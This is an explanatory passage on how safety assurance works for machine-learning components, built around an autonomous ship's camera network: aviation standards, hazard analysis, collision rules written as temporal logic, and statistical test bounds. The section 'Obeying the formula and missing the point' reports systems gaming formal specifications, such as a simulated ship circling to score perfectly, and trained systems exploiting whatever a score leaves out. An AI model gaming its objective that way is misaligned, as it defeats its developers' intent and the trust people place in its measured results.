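EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes them as general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026. By 10 September, EASA had published neither its responses nor a second proposal, which will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

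The proposed rules apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A camera network steering a ship with nobody supervising would be closer to EASA's Level 3, advanced automation. EASA (2026) covered that level in draft technical guidance released in June 2026, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

The aviation industry is also writing its own standard. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, which has existed since 2019, is developing it under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. According to a presentation of the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standard covers only components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The camera network would meet those conditions.

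The ship's camera network might exceed the draft's limit on severity. Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft covers nothing more severe than level C. If the cameras were the ship's only protection against running down a kayaker, aviation engineers would probably rank them above C.

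The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot. It had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but it was still a draft on 2 October, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for publication, with supporting information and worked use cases planned for June 2027.

TR 5469 offers information and advice, so a developer cannot formally comply with it as they could with a standard. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3, with examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. In May 2024,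 ISO/IEC deleted an earlier project that would have put everything in a single document.

### What the records are worth

Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, gives a practical reason for insisting on process. He heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs and describes people who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He wants such developers to manage their requirements, keep track of versions and show that the concept is valid. He adds that an engineer would currently have to justify using AI in a safety system, but may one day have to explain why they left it out when it could have prevented an accident.

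Good records help prevent ordinary mistakes, such as testing a network on voyages it was trained on or installing outdated weights. An auditor can check for these mistakes without understanding how the network works. If labellers misread their instructions for a month, engineers can use the data log to find every network trained on those labels, much as a steelmaker can trace a bad plate to its cast.

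However, the records show how the team made the network, which does not determine how it behaves. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 described earlier would have had the same records apart from the random seed, so an auditor could not have told from the records which copies performed best on degraded images.

The draft aviation standard from SAE International and EUROCAE has this limit too. It describes a systematic approach to limiting development errors and unintended behaviours, but a network can still miss a kayak even if everyone followed the process.

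Learning assurance involves testing as well as paperwork. The W-shaped process includes tests of both the trained network and the version on the ship's hardware. The other records give people a reason to believe the test results. A detection rate of 97 percent is much more convincing if an auditor can see that the test images came from separate voyages, that someone checked the labels and that the team did not choose the best of 20 attempts.

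A material certificate also combines a history with a measurement, since it identifies the cast and gives the yield strength. An engineer can use the beam formula to extrapolate from the yield strength, but has no comparable way to extrapolate from the model's 97 percent test result.

If the owner moves the ship from the fjords to a tropical strait, the data records will at least show that the test set contains no tropical fishing boats. The classification society could then refuse to approve the move until the team collects images there and tests the network on them.

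## How can the desired behaviour be specified well enough to check?

Even if the team collects images in the tropical strait, the classification society needs a standard for judging whether the results are good enough. The team chose machine learning for this job because nobody could write down what a kayak looks like, so that standard is hard to define. Porres, Azimi and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* that machine learning does especially well on vaguely defined problems, where a full formal specification is difficult or impossible to write. They count navigation under the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, as one of these problems.

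Engineers can avoid part of the difficulty by specifying the result instead of the method. For example, they can state the distance at which the ship must detect a kayak, even though they cannot define a kayak in pixels.

### Safety, behaviour and performance

For the ship with the camera network, a team might write these three requirements:

- Safety: the ship does not hit a small craft or pass within 400 m of one in open water.
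- Desired behaviour: the ship gives way early and visibly, by completing a turn of at least 20° at least three minutes before it would have reached the craft.
- Performance: the camera network detects a small craft at least four metres long at a range of one nautical mile.

A ship can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, it may miss every kayak but frighten the people in them by swerving at the last moment. Only the performance requirement applies to the network alone, so it is the only one the team can check without the rest of the ship.

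Research on ship navigation algorithms has paid more attention to safety than to behaviour. Porres and colleagues reviewed 132 papers on these algorithms from 2010 to 2020. In 82 percent of them, the definition of safety was based on how close two vessels would come, or how soon they would reach their closest point. Only 48 percent of the papers described algorithms intended to follow the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

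### From an accident to a requirement

The range of one nautical mile should come from an analysis of the whole ship. One method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. As *E-LENS* (2025) outlines, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system's control structure, look for control actions that would cause a hazard, and work out how each could occur.

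STPA also covers accidents in which every part works but the parts interact badly, which a failure modes and effects analysis does not. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) makes this point in analysing a ship's ballast controls. This coverage makes STPA suitable for learned components, and *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys such uses. Aviation analysts also use STPA, as in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), which covers electric aircraft that take off vertically.

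In the ship example, the loss is the death of someone in a small craft, and the hazard is the ship passing within 400 m of that craft. The cameras feed the network, the network feeds the navigation system, and the navigation system commands the rudder and engine. A remote operator can override the navigation system.

A turn is one control action that could cause the hazard if it does not happen, happens when it should not, starts too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. The analysts might write down, as an unsafe control action, that the navigation system starts its turn too late to pass a small craft at 400 m.

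They then ask why the turn might be late. The network may miss a kayak that is only four pixels wide. The operator may have suspended automatic turns and forgotten to restore them. Or the network may detect the kayak in most images but not all, while the navigation system needs ten detections in a row before it turns, so that it does not swerve for waves. If the network detects the kayak in 95 percent of images, and the misses are independent, a run of ten takes about 13 images on average. At 70 percent it takes about 115, or nearly two minutes at one image per second. In that time a ship at 12 knots travels about 700 m, even though no component has failed.

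The range follows from some geometry. If the ship turns 20° when it is a distance d from a stationary boat, it passes the boat at a distance of

d × sin 20° = 0.342 d.

To pass the boat at a distance of 400 m, the ship must have turned by the time it is 1,170 m away. Suppose the navigation system needs 30 seconds to confirm the boat and the ship needs another 60 seconds to turn. At 12 knots, or 6.2 metres per second, the ship covers about 555 m in that time. The system must therefore start confirming the boat at least 1,725 m away, or 0.93 nautical miles.

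A more exact requirement is that, within its ODD, the camera network must detect a craft at least four metres long from one nautical mile away, consistently enough for the navigation system to confirm the craft within 30 seconds. A per-image detection rate alone does not show that the network meets this requirement, because misses in successive images of the same kayak are rarely independent.

The calculation also assumes that the kayak is stationary. A nautical mile is 1,852 m, which leaves 127 m to spare, but a kayaker paddling towards the ship at 3 knots would cover 139 m in the 90 seconds. The team could require a longer detection range from the network, but kayaks would then appear even smaller in the images. If it considers the whole ship and not only the network, it could instead slow the ship to 8 knots, which would reduce the total for a stationary boat to about 1,540 m.

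If the analysts repeat the exercise for a turn that should not happen, such as a swerve into a ferry's path to avoid a wave, they get a limit on false detections. STPA does not determine how rare a missed kayak must be, which depends on how much the radar and the operator contribute. Like the list of conditions used to check the data, STPA covers only what someone has thought of.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

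*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) works through the last step in more detail, using the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. When the car is 50 m away, its object detection component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The requirement does not yet mention machine learning, and any kind of component could meet it.

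The next version applies to a network that draws boxes. No box may be more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. The guidance then gives examples of more detailed requirements:

| Concern | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Position | Within 5 pixels of the true position in each frame |
| Presence | Identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
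| Lighting | Perform as required across the defined range of lighting conditions |
| Pose | Identify a person whatever their pose relative to the camera |

A tester can check each of these against labelled images, but the numbers are illustrative and do not transfer to other systems. Suppose the ship's camera is 25 m above the water and the ship estimates a boat's distance from how far below the horizontal it appears. With the 60-degree, 1,920-pixel camera from the earlier example, a boat one nautical mile away is about 25 pixels below the horizontal. An error of 5 pixels would put it at 1,540 m or 2,320 m. That is far too inaccurate for the turn calculated above, although the same pixel error may be acceptable for a car at 50 m.

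The accuracy figure can also be misleading. If accuracy means the share of frames the network judges correctly, and 7 percent of frames contain a person, a network that never detects anyone scores 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and note that some errors have worse consequences than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph. For the ship, the team would need at least separate limits on missed boats and false detections.

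Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements its developers work to. The gap grows when a machine takes over decisions that people used to make, because a human driver or officer could fill in what the requirements left out.

### Rules written for mariners

The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, are far from a checkable specification. Rule 8 requires a vessel to act in ample time and with due regard to good seamanship, but it quantifies neither. *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), by Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues at the classification society DNV, lists "safe speed", "readily apparent" and "safe distance" among the other terms that navigators have to interpret.

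Under Rule 2, as reproduced by My Sailing Course (2017), following the other rules does not excuse neglecting a precaution required by the "ordinary practice of seamen". A ship could therefore satisfy every specific rule and still be at fault.

Developers have to choose numbers even where the collision regulations give none. Many collision-avoidance programs keep the ship out of a zone around each other vessel, but *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (2020) notes that the regulations do not define this zone, so implementations differ. They also differ on what counts as meeting head-on, where both vessels must turn to starboard (right), with some researchers allowing 5° either side of the bow and others 10°. Suppose another ship approaches from 7° to port (left) of the bow, on a course 7° away from directly opposite. A program set to 10° treats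 this as head-on and turns, while one set to 5° treats it as a crossing in which the other ship must give way, and holds its course.

The correct behaviour towards a kayak is even harder to specify. The crossing rule applies between power-driven vessels, which include a dinghy with an outboard motor but not a kayak. No rule states whether a ship or a kayak gives way in open water, so the team has to rely on seamanship for the craft it most wants to protect.

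### One rule as a formula

Researchers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things must be true, so that a computer can check them. The University of Bremen's *Towards Safe Navigation by Formalizing Navigation Rules* was an early attempt. Krasowski and Althoff published a fuller set in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021) and revised it in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024). The 2021 set is for two power-driven vessels on the open sea in good visibility.

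When two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard side must give way. With the 2024 values filled in, the rule has this form:

G ( C → ( F[0,130] T ∧ F[60,200] S ) )

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and". F[0,130] means "at some moment in the next 130 seconds". The letters stand for conditions that a computer can calculate from positions, courses and speeds:

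- C: a crossing encounter is starting and, if neither ship changes course or speed, will last at least 60 seconds. The other ship is between 5° and 112.5° to starboard, is heading towards the left, and is on a collision course with no more than 420 seconds to go.
- T: the ship has turned at least 20° to starboard.
- S: the ships are no longer on a collision course.

Two ships travelling at 15 knots on courses at right angles close at 15 × √2 = 21.2 knots, or 10.9 metres per second, so the 420-second limit corresponds to about 4,600 m, or 2.5 nautical miles. The ship then has 130 seconds to complete its 20° turn. If it takes the full 130 seconds and neither ship has changed course before then, they are still about 1.7 nautical miles apart. The ships must no longer be on a collision course by 200 seconds.

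The formula replaces "in ample time" with 130 seconds and "readily apparent" with 20°, so anyone who checks a recorded voyage against it will get the same answer. But a ship that takes 131 seconds breaks the rule, however sensible the reason. The deadline is also a choice, and was 120 seconds in the 2021 version.

Krasowski and Althoff tested the 2021 version on the recorded tracks of more than 1,200 vessels off the United States, and on average 98 percent complied with all the rules. This suggests that the numbers are not absurd, but it is weaker evidence that they capture good seamanship, because a vessel that never has to give way automatically satisfies the crossing formula. The tracks also came from identification transponders, which kayaks and small fishing boats often lack.

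Signal temporal logic, a related language, gives a score instead of a yes or no. In Pedersen and colleagues' version, the score runs from −1 to 1. A score above zero means the ship kept the rule, and a score just above zero means it nearly broke it. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) calculate a range of scores covering the positions that the other vessel might reach in waves. If the range includes zero, the condition may or may not hold. They have tried this method on physical model vessels.

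Some of the judgement that the COLREGs require cannot be written as formulas. If the other vessel fails to give way, the ship must do what it can at the last minute to minimise the risk, but the COLREGs do not specify what minimising the risk means. Krasowski and Althoff therefore could not write a formula for it and programmed three emergency manoeuvres instead. With three or more vessels, the rules can require a ship to turn for one vessel and hold its course for another, without explaining how to resolve the conflict.

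Experts also disagree about the translation. Pedersen and colleagues object that the 2024 order of priority could let an overtaking vessel become a crossing vessel partway through the manoeuvre, which Rule 13 forbids.

### Obeying the formula and missing the point

A precise specification can be met in a way that nobody intended. Pedersen and colleagues' simulation arguably contains an example. A ship must turn to starboard for a vessel it meets head-on, but keep its course and speed for another vessel crossing from port. When the ship simply turned to starboard, it passed too close to the crossing vessel and scored −1 on the rule about holding course. In another run, it made a full circle before turning to starboard and scored above zero on every rule the researchers applied, including a perfect 1 for holding course.

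Pedersen and colleagues count the ship's full circle as satisfactory. A ship's master might defend it too, since circling is a recognised way to delay. But during the turn, people on the other two vessels would have found it hard to guess where the ship was going.

The problem gets worse if developers train a system to maximise the score, because the system tends to learn to exploit whatever the score leaves out. One answer is to use the rules as hard limits. In their 2024 work, Krasowski and Althoff trained some simulated ships with a reward for following the COLREGs and restricted others to manoeuvres that a program had checked against the formulas. In constructed test encounters, the rewarded ships collided 2.85 percent of the time, barely better than the 3.13 percent for ships without that reward. The restricted ships never collided or broke a formalised rule, but they reached their destination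 slightly less often, in 86.3 percent of encounters against 90.7 percent.

Hard limits stop the ship from breaking a rule to save time, but they do not correct a badly written rule. The guarantee also assumes exact data on the other vessel's position, course and speed, which a ship does not have when it relies on a camera network to find kayaks.

The requirements themselves therefore need validation. Hawkins and colleagues recommend having experts review them and simulating a system that obeys them exactly, to see whether it behaves as people wanted. If an experienced mariner objected to the full circle in simulation, the team could add a limit on unnecessary turning. Automatic searches are less help here. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) looks for violations of Krasowski and Althoff's rules, but such a search cannot flag a manoeuvre that satisfies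 the formula and alarms people nearby.

Another response is to leave the law vague and use the numbers only for testing. In a legal thesis, Movaghar (2023) argues that the COLREGs should stay qualitative, with some amendments for autonomous ships. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, Porathe (2019) asks whether words such as "early" and "substantial" need numbers, and argues that an autonomous ship's behaviour must make sense to people on other vessels.

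The team could test directly whether the ship gives way visibly by showing experienced mariners the first minute of a manoeuvre, as seen from the other vessel, and asking them what the ship is about to do. If most of them guess wrong, the ship has not given way visibly, even if it turned 20° in time.

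## What does a test set show about cases it does not contain?

Once the requirements are numerical, the team can test the camera network against them, but only on boats the team has pictures of, and the ship will meet others. In the running example, the network missed 60 of the 2,000 small craft in the test set, or 3 percent.

The team can use statistics to extend the test result to boats outside the test set only if the test boats are a random sample of the boats the ship will meet, each picked independently of the others. The labels must also be right, and the team must have finished the network before looking at the results.

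### How many boats are enough?

Let p be the true miss rate over all the boats the ship could meet, and p̂ the miss rate in a test of n boats. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If the team wants this chance to be at most δ, it sets the right-hand side to δ and solves for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the miss rate to within 0.01 with 99.9 percent confidence means setting ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.001. Then n must be at least ln(2,000) / 0.0002, or about 38,000 boats. Raising the confidence to 99.99 percent increases n only to about 49,500, but halving ε quadruples n.

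The formula has no term for the size of the network or the number of possible images, so a test can be informative about boats that are not in it, even though nobody understands the weights.

With only 2,000 boats and 60 misses, the measured miss rate is 3 percent, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The true miss rate could then be as high as 6 percent, so this margin is too wide to show that the network meets the requirement to find 95 percent of boats. An exact calculation puts the true rate between about 2.3 and 3.8 percent, which meets the requirement. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it also holds for miss rates near 50 percent, where results vary most by chance.

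For rarer failures, the team might aim for a test with no misses at all. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n boats in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

A clean run of about 30,000 boats therefore supports a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. If the rate were that high or higher, at most one such test in twenty would come out clean. A test planned to allow one miss would need about 47,400 boats. (These are rates per boat. Failure rates per hour for a whole ship also depend on how often it meets boats and on its other equipment.)

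Independence is easy to lose. Suppose the team has 38,000 images, but they show only 380 boats, with 100 images of each. If the correlation between misses in two images of the same boat is 0.5, the images are worth only

38,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 750

independent ones.

Choosing between versions also requires more test boats. If the team tests k versions on the same boats and wants the margin to hold for all of them, the 2 in the formula becomes 2k. For 20 versions, the required number of boats rises from 38,000 to about 53,000. This applies only to versions that the team fixed before testing. If the team adjusts the network after looking at the missed boats, it needs a new test set.

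### Bounds from the size of the network

Training is also a choice between versions, but there are far more of them. The network's file on the ship has 20 million weights of 8 bits each, so it could hold any of 2^160,000,000 networks. To use the training images instead of a separate test set, the team could put this number in place of k. It would then need about 555 billion independent training images to guarantee that the true error is within 0.01 of the training error, and labelling them at one image per second would take more than 17,000 years.

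The classical theory replaces the number of networks with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of examples for which some choice of weights can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The bound that Cima and colleagues give in their report for EASA and Daedalean has this form, where n is now the number of training examples:

gap ≤ √( ( d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / n )

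For common types of network, d grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers. Even if d were only 20 million, a gap of 0.01 would take about 2.5 trillion images.

These bounds are loose because they must hold for every network the file could contain, including ones that have only memorised the training images. Training rarely produces such a network when the labels are sensible, but the formula does not account for this.

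PAC-Bayes bounds give some credit. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before training, the team chooses a probability distribution P over possible weights, for example one centred on the starting weights. After training, it chooses another distribution, Q, centred on the trained weights with some random noise added. With probability at least 1 − δ, networks drawn from Q satisfy

average true error ≤ average training error + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n )

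KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. The penalty now depends on how far training moved the weights from what the team expected, not on how many networks are possible. With a million training images and a KL of 20,000, the penalty is 0.10. A network with a training error of 1 percent would have a true error of at most 11 percent.

Researchers call such a bound "non-vacuous" because it is below 100 percent. It would still be too weak to show that the ship finds 95 percent of boats. In this form, it also applies to a network with noisy weights instead of the fixed one on board. A separate test of 38,000 boats gives a margin of one percentage point.

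Several approaches could tighten the bounds. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the KL divergence. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether accounting for such rescaling can help. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses substitute models that are easier to certify, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) uses the quality of a network's internal representations. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved bounds that do not depend on the VC dimension or on how many surplus weights the network has, and tested them on handwritten digits. But these bounds depend partly on the geometry of the training and test sets, so applying them to new images still requires knowing what those images are like.

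Cima and colleagues base the use of machine learning in safety-critical systems on the ability to bound the error on unseen data. They accept bounds derived from the complexity of the network, from testing, or from both, provided the unseen data comes from the correct distribution. They note that because the bounds usually do not depend on how the team trained the network, the team can calculate them directly for the version on the ship's processor, without having to prove that the conversion preserved everything.

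The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), from the EASA project, is more cautious about these bounds. It lists misunderstanding them among the common pitfalls in developing AI systems, citing the misleading weight-size measures mentioned earlier. For a network like the one on the ship, the test set is the more practical source of a bound.

### Conformal prediction

So far the team has fixed the threshold for accepting a box and then measured the miss rate. In conformal prediction, the team instead fixes the miss rate and uses held-out data to set the threshold.

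Suppose the team sets aside 999 boats for this purpose and records the highest score the network gives each one. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest and uses the 950th, say 0.31, as the threshold. The next boat then has at least a 95 percent chance of scoring 0.31 or more.

The proof depends on ranking the new boat together with the other 999. If nothing distinguishes it from them, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95 percent chance of being in the top 950. If it is, at most 949 of the others score higher, so its score is at least as high as the 950th highest of theirs. In general, for a miss rate of α and n other boats, the team uses the score whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

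This method works for any network, but with a bad one the threshold must be so low that the ship would swerve to avoid waves. If 50 or more of the 999 boats get no box, the threshold drops to zero and the guarantee is useless. For a classifier that names the type of craft, the same method produces a set of labels, such as "kayak or dinghy", that contains the correct label 95 percent of the time.

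The 95 percent is an average over all boats. Like the overall detection rate, it could hold even if the network missed every kayak. The team can calibrate kayaks separately if it has at least 19 of them. With exactly 19, the threshold is the lowest score any of them received. At sea, though, the system would have to know that it is looking at a kayak before applying the kayak threshold. A cautious team would use the lower of the two thresholds for everything and accept more false detections.

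The guarantee also requires exchangeability, the assumption that the 1,000 boats were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but it still fails when the first 999 boats come from a fjord and the next one comes from a tropical strait.

### When use differs from the test

Even a careful attempt to copy a test set can produce a harder one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard image collection, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing classifiers dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain only about two points of that drop, according to Hoeffding's inequality at 99.9 percent confidence. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the classifiers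 had not simply been over-tuned to the old ones.

A change of place can matter more. For *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with roughly as many weights as the ship's camera network to identify animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Its average F1 score, where 100 means no missed or misidentified animals, was 47.0 on new pictures from the same cameras and 31.0 on pictures from cameras in other places. The kinds of animals were the same, but the backgrounds, lighting and mix of species had changed.

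Today's largest models are far more capable, but a high average can also hide their failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the benchmark.

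Part of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The stricter score is still closer to what a ship needs, because the navigation system in the earlier example turns the ship only after ten detections in a row.

The 86 percent does not predict how often these models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They wanted to find weaknesses, so they chose a different mix of questions from the one users ask.

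The mix matters for the camera network too. Suppose the team sorts the 2,000 test boats into four groups:

| Group | Miss rate | Share in the fjords | Share in the strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorboats, clear weather | 1% | 80% | 30% |
| Motorboats, rain | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Kayaks and open boats, clear weather | 10% | 8% | 30% |
| Kayaks and open boats, rain | 45% | 2% | 20% |

Multiplying each miss rate by its share and adding the results gives 3 percent in the fjords, the original test result. With the same four miss rates, the network would miss 13.3 percent in the strait.

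The new figure is also less certain. The 45 percent comes from only 40 boats, so it could easily be 15 points too high or too low, which would move the total for the strait by 3 points. And the calculation assumes that a tropical fishing boat is as easy to detect as an open boat in Norway. If it isn't, the miss rates will be different, and reweighting the old results won't show by how much.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

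The shares in the table are a crude operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. A finer version of the calculation appears in work by Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the space of all possible inputs into small cells and calculate

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

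where λᵢ is the probability that the network gives a wrong answer in cell i, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell, and λ is the overall failure rate per input. The method has four steps:

1. Make the cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. The researchers base the size on the smallest distance between two recorded examples with different labels.
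2. Estimate the profile by placing a small hump of probability on each recorded example and adding up the humps.
3. Generate random inputs in each cell and count the network's wrong answers. If a cell contains recorded examples, their label is the correct answer. If it is empty, the network's own majority answer counts as correct. If the labels in a cell conflict, it counts as failing every time.
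4. Multiply, add up, and carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to the total.

On a toy problem with points in a square, two classes and 62,500 cells, the estimated failure rate was 0.49 percent, while the network's ordinary test error was 1.8 percent. These figures should be close if the test points represent actual use, because both then estimate the same quantity. One possible reason for the gap is that the network's own vote determines the correct label in empty cells, so consistent errors there are counted as correct.

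Images have too many dimensions for this, so Dong and colleagues used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimated the profile from those. They then examined only the regions around a sample of the recorded images. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to compare ordinary networks with ones that had undergone adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images.

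| Network | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the two measures rank the networks differently. The estimate treats every small alteration of a recorded image as equally likely, with each colour value shifted by up to a tenth of its range. If real cameras produced that kind of noise, the adversarially trained network would be the safer choice. If the images in use look like the clean test images, it would make almost twice as many mistakes as the other network. Neither the networks' weights nor the test set shows which kind of image will occur in use.

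Dong and colleagues also tried the method on vehicles. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage, in a virtual tank. Adversarial training reduced the estimated failure rate but lowered average precision on ordinary test images from 0.92 to 0.85 (1 is a perfect detection score). On a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs, average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and for the one-way sign it fell to 0.52. The researchers took this as a warning that adversarial training can make a network less reliable overall.

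In a third case, a medical model with only 11 inputs, the method's result matched that of a plain simulation using 100,000 random samples. This match supports the calculation, but it does not show whether the assumed inputs resemble real patients.

The method depends on the recorded data matching actual use, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this "may not hold in practice". Developers usually collect roughly equal numbers of each type of object so that the network learns them all, regardless of how often each appears in use. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting the profile with expert knowledge, simulation or data from similar products, and updating it in service. In the underwater study, they also left out images with more than one type of object, although a ship in a busy strait will take many such images.

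### A guarantee in two parts

The cell method produces an estimate rather than a guarantee. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a network cannot provide a guarantee by itself. To obtain one, they propose pairing the network with a monitor that compares each new input with past ones.

The monitor groups past images that produced similar internal values in the network. It draws a box around each group's values and marks the box as good or bad according to whether the network was right about those images. It accepts the network's answer for a new image if the image's values fall in a good box, and rejects it if they fall in a bad one.

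One part of the guarantee covers errors inside a box. It has the form

P( error in box b ≤ ε_b ) > 1 − δ_b

and the team can calculate it with the formulas at the start of this section. If 3,000 random images fall in a good box and the network is right about all of them, its error rate there is below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. For 100 boxes to meet that limit together, with 95 percent confidence overall, each would need about 7,600 images, or 760,000 in total. The images should not be the ones the team used to draw the boxes, or the result will look too good.

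The other part covers how often a future image will fall inside any box. If 4 percent of 38,000 fresh images fall outside every box, we can be 99.9 percent confident that the true share is at most 5 percent. The ship would need a safe response for those images.

Bensalem and colleagues want to combine the two parts into a single limit on the network's error in operation, but leave the derivation to future work. They concede that such a limit would be weaker than a proof that failures cannot happen, but they consider such a proof infeasible because the environment is uncertain.

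Both parts again assume that the images come from the operational profile. After a move to the strait, the crew could notice if many more images fell outside the boxes, because counting them doesn't require labels. A rise in errors inside the boxes would be harder to notice. If the network represents an unfamiliar fishing boat in the same way as a patch of foam, the image could fall in a good box marked "no boat".

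Before relying on the network, a team can check part of the profile by recording images on the new route. Dong and colleagues note that this needs no manual labelling. Judging whether the recordings are representative is harder. The MLEAP Consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect how complete and representative data is. None of the methods it tested could isolate even some of these factors, and every method needed careful interpretation by experts.

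Rare encounters are the hardest to check. If the network always misses a kind of encounter that occurs once in 10,000, a record of 30,000 independent encounters still has a 5 percent chance of containing none of that kind.

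## How much operating experience is needed, and what has it shown?

A team can also test the whole ship by operating it and counting accidents. This avoids several problems with test sets. Encounters occur in their true proportions for the ship's route, and nobody has to label boats in images. The count also includes the effect of everything else that might prevent a collision when the network misses a kayak, such as the radar, the remote operator and the kayaker's own efforts to get out of the way. But serious accidents are rare, so a short run without one shows very little.

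### How long is long enough?

The earlier rule for a test with no misses, about 3/p boats at 95 percent confidence, has a counterpart for time. If accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT). To keep that probability at or below α, the team needs

T ≥ ln(1/α) / λ.

At 95 percent confidence, where α is 0.05, this is about 3/λ.

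Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by operation alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 342,000 years for one aircraft. The requirement is not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that, at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

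The numbers for cars are smaller. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, started from the 32,719 people killed on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would need

3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough for the equivalent claim about injuries.

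For the ship, suppose that crewed ships of the same type hit a small craft once in 1,000 ship-years. This rate is invented. A real one would need data from similar ships on similar routes, and the records may be incomplete because a large ship can hit a kayak without anyone on board noticing. At the invented rate, the autonomous version would need 3,000 ship-years without such a collision, which would take a fleet of ten ships 300 years.

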